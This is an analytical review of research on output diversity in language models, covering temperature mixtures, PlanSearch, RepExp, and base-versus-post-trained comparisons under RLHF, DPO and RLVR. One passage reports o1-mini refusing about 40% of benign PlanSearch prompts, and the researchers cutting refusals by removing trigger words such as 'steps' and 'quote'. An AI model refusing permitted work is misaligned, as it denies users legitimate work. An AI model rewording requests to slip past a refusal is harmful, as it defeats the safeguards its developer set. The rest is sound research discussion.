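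A larger set of measurements suggests that a well-chosen single temperature gives most of the benefit of a mixture. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They used two Qwen3 models, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. On almost every question, the success rate had a single peak, either at zero or at a positive temperature. They then computed the best way to divide K samples among the temperatures. This ideal mixture beat any single temperature kept the same for every K by about 10% for at least some values of K, but its advantage was much smaller when they chose the single temperature separately for each K.

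Orly and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a mixture has to divide its samples between temperatures. Suppose one problem has a 10% success rate at a low temperature and zero at a high one, another has the reverse, and both have a 6% rate at a temperature in between. Splitting 20 samples per problem evenly between the two extremes gives each problem ten useful attempts and a 65% chance of a solution. Taking all 20 at the intermediate temperature gives each a 71% chance. When success rates are low, splitting is better only if the best rate is more than twice the intermediate rate, and most problems of similar difficulty have temperature ranges that overlap too much for that.

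The second reason is that temperature matters most for problems whose success rate is near 1/K. The model solves much easier problems at almost any reasonable temperature and fails much harder ones regardless. With K = 100, a developer therefore mainly needs a temperature that suits problems with a success rate of about 1%. Wu and colleagues compared their mixture with a default of 0.6 that they had not tuned for 1,024 samples, so part of their 7.3-point gain probably came from correcting a poor default.

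### Searching over plans

Wang and colleagues found that repeated sampling, even at high temperatures, often produced programs that differed in small details and shared the same mistaken idea. PlanSearch, their alternative, varies the plan before the model writes any code:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several observations about it, usually three to six. An observation is a hint such as "use binary search".
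2. The method forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty subset.
3. For each subset, the model receives the problem and the chosen observations and derives new ones from them. The method again forms every subset of at most two.
4. For each of these second-order subsets, the model writes a solution in plain language. A further prompt supposes that this solution is wrong and asks for criticism, which leads to a second solution.
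5. The model turns each solution into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

With five observations in the first round and four in each branch of the second, PlanSearch forms 16 subsets, then 11 more for each of those, and produces two solutions for each combination. That makes 352 programs, within the 300 to 400 it typically produced per problem. The method doesn't check the observations, and many may be wrong, but each first-round observation appears in only 5 of the 16 subsets, so an error in one doesn't affect the other 11.

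Two experiments with GPT-4o-mini motivated the design. In one, fixing a solution sketch pushed success rates towards 0% or 100%. Some of that effect is automatic, because fixing any part of an output leaves less to vary. A comparison with fixing an equally long piece of code would have shown how much the idea in the sketch contributed.

In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues collected GPT-4o programs that passed all their tests and had a model describe each one in plain language. They then gave GPT-4o-mini each problem with the description. Even a description of about ten tokens raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate considerably, and longer ones raised it further. The smaller model could therefore write many of these programs when given the right idea.

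The main results are for LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, using problems published between May and September 2024. IdeaSearch is a simpler method in which the model writes a single plan for each candidate and a separate call turns it into code. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated sampling, 200 attempts | IdeaSearch, 200 attempts | PlanSearch, 200 attempts |
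|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

The first four models show large gains. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 15.3 points with repeated sampling and by a further 21.4 points with PlanSearch. PlanSearch also scored highest for every model on two easier programming benchmarks, where there was less room to improve. All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can solve.

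With o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, PlanSearch solved fewer problems than repeated sampling when given few attempts, and was only half a percentage point ahead at 200 attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that there was little room to improve above 90%, and that combining search methods brings diminishing returns, since o1-mini already uses extra computation on each answer.

They also had to change the method. The model at first refused about 40% of the PlanSearch prompts, apparently because OpenAI was trying to keep the model's chain of thought hidden. Removing words such as "steps" and "quote" reduced refusals to below 0.5%, and GPT-4o answered the prompts that were still refused. They also left out the pseudocode stage. A fairer test would use a reasoning model on problems that it still fails after hundreds of attempts.

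PlanSearch generates all its programs for a problem from one tree of observations, so the reported pass@200 is the chance that 200 programs drawn from that tree include a correct one. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model started again with new observations.

PlanSearch also uses more tokens, averaging 1,428 per program over the three benchmarks, against 244 for repeated sampling. At 200 attempts, the table therefore compares about 286,000 tokens per problem with about 49,000. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, PlanSearch did better only above roughly 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for about 41 programs by repeated sampling or seven by PlanSearch. Its advantage at large token counts was smaller than the table suggests.

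The number of programs submitted for full testing matters too, for example in a contest that penalises wrong submissions. LiveCodeBench problems come with a few public tests. When programs that failed these tests were discarded, PlanSearch reached 77.1% with 20 submissions, about the same as with 200 unfiltered submissions. The model still has to generate the programs that the filter discards.

### Whether varied ideas caused the gain

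Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to idea diversity, mainly on the basis of a correlation. Using up to 40 programs per problem, they measured D, the share of program pairs that a judge model labeled as using different ideas. They then compared D with the relative gain from pass@1 to pass@200 for each combination of model and search method. Combinations with higher D had larger gains on all three benchmarks.

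Scores on LiveCodeBench ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. If a model's programs are divided equally among m ideas, D approaches (m − 1)/m as the number of programs grows, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to two equally common ideas and 0.6 to two and a half. According to the judge, then, even the most varied searches typically covered the equivalent of only two or three ideas per problem.

Using relative gains may make the correlation look stronger than the underlying effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77.0% with PlanSearch. That would be a relative gain of 91% from a pass@1 of 40.3%, its score under repeated sampling, but 157% from a pass@1 of 30%. PlanSearch lowered pass@1 for several models, so part of its larger relative gain comes from a lower starting score. At the other end of the plot, o1-mini solved 69.5% of problems on the first attempt, so its relative gain could not have exceeded 44%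 however varied its programs were.

The improvement could also come from planning, since a model that reasons about a problem in words may write better code for reasons unrelated to variety. IdeaSearch gives a rough estimate of the effect of planning alone, because it has no tree of observations and no rule that makes plans differ. For the first four models in the table, it achieves between 53% and 79% of PlanSearch's improvement over repeated sampling at 200 attempts. But Wang and colleagues found that writing out a plan also increased diversity, so this comparison can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of diversity.

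The fall in pass@1 is some evidence for the diversity explanation, because pass@1 should have risen if planning had made every attempt better. But pass@1 could also fall while pass@200 rises if planning helped on hard problems and the longer chain of prompts caused errors on easy ones.

In ablations of PlanSearch with GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, changing the maximum subset size made little difference, and the pseudocode and revision stages added only small gains. Adding layers of observations improved pass@k for k above about 50. These tests also don't establish that more varied ideas caused PlanSearch's gains, because none of them changed only how much the ideas differed while keeping the amount of planning the same.

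### Choosing varied candidates from a pool

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Its method, RepExp, samples a large pool of answers in the ordinary way, then selects k that differ from each other to send to the verifier. The control selects k answers at random from the same pool, so the two conditions differ only in how answers are selected.

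To compare answers, RepExp uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. It averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and compresses the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The first answer is chosen at random. Each later choice is the answer with the highest novelty score

novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the answers already chosen

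Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that keeps Σ invertible. The score is high when h points in a direction that the chosen answers have not covered. If all vectors have length 1 and λ is set to 1 for simplicity, an answer pointing the same way as one earlier choice scores 1/2. After three such choices it scores 1/4, while an answer at right angles to all of them scores 1.

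Tuyls and colleagues measured the average number of answers the verifier had to check before it found a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, verifier efficiency improved by more than 50% on four benchmarks: two sets of mathematics problems, one set of short programming tasks, and Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The improvement was largest on hard questions. On the hardest Game of 24 problems, finding a correct answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 took about a third as many checks as with random selection.

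This supports the mathematical argument for choosing candidates that differ. However, a candidate can have novel hidden states without containing a new idea. Weak models such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative.

RepExp also failed to help when the pool came from sampling at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the method counted incoherent answers as novel even though they were incorrect. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems, RepExp beat random selection from every other pool they tried, including pools made with top-p sampling and at a low temperature. RepExp on an ordinary pool at a temperature of 1 also beat random selection from any of the other pools, so choosing among ordinary answers worked better than making the sampling more random.

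RepExp reduces verifier calls but not computation, because the model has to generate the whole pool first. If checks are easy to run, as unit tests are, a user could check every answer in the pool. The method is more useful when each check needs an expert or a laboratory.

In a preliminary test of that case, Tuyls and colleagues used ESM3-open, a model trained on proteins, to generate 2,048 sequences at each length they tested. Random selection needed 240.3 checks on average to find a plausible protein, and RepExp needed 6.7. They judged plausibility by the confidence scores of a structure-prediction program, so the result doesn't show how many of the proteins would work in a laboratory.

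They also tried to avoid the pool by adding a novelty bonus to the logits at every token, to steer each new answer away from previous ones as the model writes it. On 200 of the hardest solvable MATH problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did worse with the bonus than with ordinary sampling at small budgets. The bonus gave better results only after 512 to 640 answers, depending on its size. It also required at least one extra pass through the model per token, so it would need a still larger advantage per answer to be worthwhile at equal computation.

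## Comparisons of released base and post-trained models

How much a search can achieve without retraining depends on what diversity post-training has removed. The quickest way to check for a loss of diversity is to run a base model and its post-trained successor on the same prompts. This requires no training, but the cause of any difference is hard to identify.

### An early observation with the wrong explanation

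In 2022, users of OpenAI's API noticed that text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, gave nearly the same answer every time they asked it some questions, while davinci, the original GPT-3, gave many different answers to each. Even at a temperature of 1, when asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to this question. It often assigned a probability above 99% to the next token in that reply. Users called this mode collapse, a term borrowed from research on generative adversarial networks.

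The same thing happened with random numbers. When the range was 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, depending on the wording of the prompt. Describing the number as the roll of a fair die didn't remove the bias.

Raising the temperature did not restore variety to the tuned model's answers. It should have if, as some people suspected, the model was simply behaving like davinci at a lower temperature. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense, while the stock phrases kept their high probabilities. Users also rewrote part of a stock answer and let the model continue from there with greedy decoding. It often returned to the same conclusion, in one case with an identical final sentence.

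Many people, including those who documented the behaviour most thoroughly, attributed it to RLHF, but later learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had said only that it trained the model on the same human feedback data with a similar but slightly different method. The model's base was probably not davinci either, although the likelier candidate, code-davinci-002, gave random numbers that were about as evenly distributed as davinci's. The difference in behaviour was therefore real, but it was evidence about an unpublished post-training method rather than RLHF.

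Some of this narrowing is intended. If a claim is 80% likely to be true given a model's training data, a base model might answer "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest, while a good assistant would answer "probably" every time. Tests of diversity are therefore easier to interpret on tasks where the model should vary its output across runs.

### Tasks that require unpredictability

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used such tasks on models with better-documented training. It compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions. One was Meta's own instruct model, and the other three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly published post-training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

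They first asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. Each of the eleven numbers should come up equally often, so a model that narrows its answers is not removing mistakes. All the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's instruct model gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. On a standard measure of distance from a uniform distribution, the post-trained models were at least roughly ten times as far away as the base models. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

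The result changed when the models wrote ten numbers in a single output. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models then used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Yet sequences without repeats were the most common kind from every post-trained model.

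That is a poor imitation of chance but useful for search. A post-trained model that can see its earlier answers may cover more possibilities than the same model starting fresh each time, which is consistent with the mathematical argument for generating candidates that depend on each other. The 8-billion-parameter models benefited less, and their post-trained versions remained far more uneven than the base model.

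West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probability of each move. The program always countered the most likely move, so a predictable player lost heavily. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 at hide-and-seek.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
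|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column but was still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, its most likely move typically had a probability of about one half. Within the Tulu series, the SFT model was always closest to the base model. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

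In a small contest judged by people, base models wrote the most original poems, while post-trained models seemed to trade originality for pleasantness. Writing poems is closer to how people use language models than generating random integers is, but a small contest is much weaker evidence than thousands of sampled numbers.

### Programming with many attempts

None of these tasks involves finding a correct answer. The comparison that matters for repeated sampling is in the appendices of Wang and colleagues' PlanSearch paper, which plot pass@k on three programming benchmarks for the base and instruct versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

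The instruct models generally did better with a single attempt. On HumanEval+ and a similar benchmark, MBPP+, all three base models matched or passed their instruct versions when k was large enough. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder competition problems, only the DeepSeek base model did. For that benchmark, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 programs per problem for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B.

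The LiveCodeBench result deserves more weight than the other two. With 200 attempts, even GPT-4o-mini solved 95% of HumanEval+, so two models can score about the same on that benchmark because few problems are left to solve. The LiveCodeBench problems were also newer, so a base model is less likely to have seen their solutions in training. The reversal appeared in only one of the two model families on LiveCodeBench, the most demanding of the three tests.

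Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to greater diversity in base models, but the mathematics of pass@k supports a narrower conclusion. A model that has the higher pass@1 but falls behind at large k must have more problems than the other model on which its success rate is at or near zero. This would happen if the model kept repeating one wrong idea on those problems, or if post-training had damaged its ability to solve certain kinds of problem.

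They also applied the public-test filter from their search experiments, and with it the base models almost always beat the instruct models' pass@1. For example, suppose a base model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and 10% of its wrong programs pass the public tests. Of every 100 programs, 10 correct and 9 wrong ones survive, so a surviving program is correct 53% of the time. That would beat an instruct model with a pass@1 of 40%.

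The base model has to write about five programs for each one that survives the filter. An instruct model would also improve if its own programs were filtered, and it is unclear from the paper whether they were. With the same 10% error rate in the tests, the instruct model in this example would rise from 40% to 87%. The filtered result therefore shows that a low-compute verifier can make up for a low pass@1, but not that a base model is the better choice when both models have access to the verifier.

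### Reinforcement learning and large k

The most extensive evidence of this reversal concerns RLVR. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics experiments used models whose developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT or DPO. Most of the base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

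The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at k = 128. Results on programming and image questions followed a similar pattern, but the starting models in those experiments had already gone through some post-training.

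The curves cross because RLVR moved the success rates on individual problems towards 0 and 1. After training, more Minerva problems had a success rate close to 1 and fewer had a low one such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of 0. This shift raises pass@1 but limits what further attempts can add. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved.

One objection is that the base models might have been lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers on hard problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts:

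| Benchmark | Model | Hard problems answered correctly | With at least one valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | After RLVR | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 7 | 5, with one further case unclear |
| AIME 2024 | After RLVR | 6 | 4 |

Luck doesn't explain most of these answers, and it is an even less likely explanation for the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. But the check is too small to show how large the base models' lead is on AIME, where one or two problems can change which model ranks higher. Measuring that lead properly would require recalculating the whole pass@k curve, counting only attempts with valid reasoning.

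In Yue and colleagues' runs, longer training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell steadily. This counts against another objection, that the runs were too short. Generating 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether RLVR on a much larger scale could beat the base model at every k. Their results therefore apply to the training recipes and model sizes that were publicly available in early 2025, and do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

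They also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's at temperature 0.6. This helped slightly, but the trained model's pass@k was still lower than the base model's, so a sharper distribution accounts for only part of the loss. They then trained a version with a KL penalty of weight 0.001, which matched the unpenalised model's pass@1 but had a much lower pass@128. This result, though from a single setting, is evidence against the idea that a KL penalty reliably preserves diversity.

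Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the base model could already produce all the reasoning in the trained model's answers. Their evidence is perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability per token. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, in the range of the base model's own most probable answers. However, they measured this on only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem, so the result illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

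Not every kind of post-training had this effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model that was trained to imitate long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It did better than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. Imitating a stronger model can teach a model solutions that it would almost never have found on its own, which can outweigh any loss of variety.

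### Repetition within one model

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so pass@k can't measure whether repeated attempts are worthwhile. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on such requests. They chose 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a product, from logs of real conversations, and sampled 50 responses to each from every model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They then used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the responses were.

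In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to one request was above 0.8. Responses to different requests typically had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the second figure makes the first look more striking than it is. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, whether or not they share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained responses from 43 of the original models and examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each response. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

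They then compared these pairs with a figure from the original study for responses sampled with min-p, which discards tokens whose probability is too low relative to that of the most probable token. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p as a way to increase diversity.

| Responses to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All responses, sampled with min-p | 81% | 61% |
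| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by language-model labels | 54% | 20% |

High similarity is therefore two to three times as common among all responses as among responses with different ideas. This ratio is approximate because the original study seems to have averaged similarities for each request before counting, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted individual pairs. Some repetition remains after the stricter comparison, but less than the original baseline suggested.

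Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two visible clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and recorded every comparison in the 750 responses. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%, compared with 90.2% and 3.3% for the 43 original models.

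Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that it was wrong to describe the responses as two clusters, because one metaphor dominates and many others appear occasionally. Repeated sampling would still produce little variety. Among responses that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this result overstates how repetitive the models are in general.

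Newer models did not vary more on this measure. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 in the 2026 test, in line with the original study. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be assigned to an idea. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the share of responses with no identifiable idea roughly doubled.

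Neither study establishes how varied human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might also choose that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced writers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Similarity between models

Drawing candidates from several models can compensate for repetition within one model, but it helps less when the models give similar responses, because they are then more likely to fail together. Jiang and colleagues found considerable overlap between models, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between responses from two different models. Models from unrelated developers sometimes used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with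 our". Two Qwen models also produced an identical motto, though such matches are more likely between models from the same family.

The lower end of that range is about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, so the similarity scores alone don't prove that two models had the same idea. Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't need a fixed threshold. For each request, they pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models, selected the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight models, whereas it would have been one if each model had its own distinctive answer.

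Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses picked at random would come from about 22 models. The observed figure lies between complete separation and complete mixing, so the models' responses overlap but still differ in recognisable ways. A mixture of models should therefore add some variety. How much it would add to a search depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, which neither study measured.

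The cause of the overlap is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar training data, or that one model's training data may include text written by another. Either could happen before post-training starts. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations from an effect of preference training, because the same models weren't measured before that training.

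### Several differences at once

A base model and its instruct version usually differ by several training stages, each with its own data. Llama 3.1's instruct version, for example, went through SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which developers generate many answers and train on the best. If its outputs vary less than the base model's, any of these stages could be responsible. Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments are easier to interpret because the models they compare differ only by reinforcement learning.

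Prompt format is a second difference between the models. Instruct models are trained with a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models are not, so researchers have to decide how to prompt both fairly. West and Potts gave each model its own format. Yue and colleagues used identical prompts without worked examples, and their base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers. Wang and colleagues put solved problems before each new one, which shows a base model what kind of text should follow.

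Prompt format can change output diversity even when the weights stay the same. In the 2022 tests, text-davinci-002 distributed its random numbers much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, and more evenly than davinci did. Much of the improvement disappeared when users put the same code inside a chat. If researchers test an instruct model with its chat template and a base model without one, they measure the combined effect of the template and training. Running the instruct model with and without its template would help separate the two.

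An unclear prompt can also make a base model look more varied than it is, because continuations that don't attempt the problem raise most diversity scores, though not pass@k.

Using the same temperature for both models doesn't make the comparison fair either, because post-training often sharpens the distribution and the best temperature depends on the model and on k. But temperature doesn't explain all of the difference. West and Potts found that the bias in random numbers persisted when they adjusted for temperature, and Yue and colleagues' trained models still trailed the base models when the entropy was matched. A stricter test for the programming comparisons would compare scores at each model's best temperature for each k.

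## Training experiments that isolate supervised, RLHF and DPO stages

Researchers who control training, or who have a checkpoint from every stage, can measure a model before and after a single stage instead of comparing only the base and final models. They have done this for SFT, RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly on models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

### RLHF on a summarisation task

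Kirk and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts. They first ran SFT on about 120,000 posts and their summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and used PPO, with β = 0.05, to train the SFT model against that reward. The RLHF model therefore differs from the SFT model only by the reinforcement learning stage.

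The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. After RLHF, per-input EAD and embedding distance were both much lower, so summaries of the same post were more alike in wording and meaning. NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully. More of it would be undesirable here, because two contradictory summaries of the same post can't both be right.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's OPT models at five sizes, on three subsets of the same data. These are the average scores for the smallest and largest models:

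| Measure | 125M, SFT | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, SFT | 6.7B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-input embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Per-input NLI | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across-input EAD | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across-input embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Across-input NLI | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

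Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, because fifteen of them would add no new n-grams. The largest RLHF model scored 0.07, so it wrote almost the same summary every time. NLI diversity also fell, unlike in the LLaMA runs, probably because near-copies entail each other. A search that sampled this model 16 times would get little more than one distinct candidate.

Across-input diversity fell much less. In the LLaMA runs it was slightly lower after RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style regardless of the input. The OPT results support this interpretation only for the smaller models. At 6.7 billion parameters, the SFT and RLHF models had equal across-input scores on all three measures.

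To separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning, Kirk and colleagues also used the LLaMA reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. On EAD and embedding distance, the selected summaries were about as diverse across inputs as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. Selecting by this reward therefore doesn't push summaries of different posts towards one style. But the comparison didn't measure diversity among summaries of the same post, which is the kind that matters for search, so it doesn't show whether the reward model consistently scores one particular summary of each post above the others.

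On summarisation, best-of-16 also beat RLHF on quality, with GPT-4 as the judge, but RLHF did better on general instructions. With a good reward model, searching over outputs from the more varied SFT model therefore produced better summaries than training on the reward, though it required 16 samples per summary. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT models may be preferable for rejection sampling and other uses that need many different outputs.

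All of these diversity results concern summarisation. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models. They suspect this is because their measures suit outputs of about a sentence and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. The SFT model may also have had little diversity before RLHF, because another group had trained it to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already gone through post-training.

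### The KL penalty and the trade-off with quality

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 on LLaMA, and found that higher penalties lowered per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the KL penalty preserved diversity. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because a strong enough penalty would leave the SFT model and its diversity unchanged. PPO may have failed to find the best model at the larger values, but the cause is unclear from these results. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues similarly found that a small KL penalty lowered pass@128.

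Kirk and colleagues report that RLHF improves output quality, including on unfamiliar inputs, but reduces diversity. The evidence on quality comes mostly from GPT-4's judgements. When they compared these with human judgements on 25 news articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF model's summary over the reference summary 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while people chose each model's summary 30% of the time. On 25 Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose each model's summary 40% of the time, while people chose the RLHF model's 48% of the time and the SFT model's 40%. These samples are too small to overturn the main result, but they leave the size of the quality gain uncertain.

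They also say it is "unclear whether this tradeoff is a fundamental one" or a weakness of current methods. They suspect that some trade-off is unavoidable but that existing methods lose more diversity than necessary. Their experiments can't settle this, because they compare only a few training methods and results from any single setting couldn't rule out a better method.

### Variety in tokens and variety in outputs

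Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but did not compare SFT with the base model. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured diversity at every step of a typical pipeline in a controlled series of models, and compared those models with some open-weight ones. They distinguished token-level diversity, which is diversity in the model's next-token predictions, from the diversity of complete outputs. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so the stage that appears responsible for a loss of diversity can depend on which kind a study measures.

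A model can have higher average token entropy than another and still produce fewer distinct ideas. Suppose one model picks at random between two unrelated essays with its first token, then always continues the chosen essay the same way. Over 100 tokens, its average entropy is 0.01 bits per token. Another model always writes the same essay but picks at random between two synonyms at 20 places. Its average entropy is 0.2 bits per token, twenty times as high, and it can produce about a million versions of that essay, but a search for ideas would do better with the first model.

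### DPO in story writing

DPO has replaced RLHF's reinforcement learning stage in many open pipelines. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) measured DPO's effect on fiction. They used existing 7-billion-parameter models from the open OLMo and OLMo 2 families because the developers had released checkpoints from the intermediate training stages.

The test used 53 prompts from a Reddit forum where people post a premise and others write stories. For each prompt, every model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. Base models often fail to produce a story when given only a premise, so each attempt began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. This made the comparison between stages fairer, but some of the variety among the 50 outputs came from the human openings.

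SFT and DPO each reduced diversity among stories for the same prompt, as measured by Vendi scores and a related entropy measure, while OLMo 2's final RLVR stage had little further effect. Two other measures compared the models' stories with human ones over all the prompts. Recall here means the share of human stories that resemble something the model wrote, and MAUVE scores how closely two collections of text match. Both fell much more with DPO than with SFT.

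Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that DPO is the main cause of the loss and that training towards human preferences is especially harmful to diversity. The first conclusion fits the two model families tested on this task. The design does not support the second, because DPO differed from SFT in its data and its position in the sequence as well as its objective. A DPO stage on different preference pairs might have removed less diversity. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study by Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced the recurring names, settings and professions in language models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

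*Narrative Flattening* compares fiction written by one family of models at the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, and reports that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. Karouzos and colleagues made a similar stage-by-stage comparison of Olmo 3, a later family from the same series.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also separated the effect of the chat template from that of training. They ran the instruct versions of five models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, both with the template and with the plain completion prompt they gave the base models. The instruct models were less diverse than their base models even with the plain prompt. The template reduced diversity further on almost every measure.

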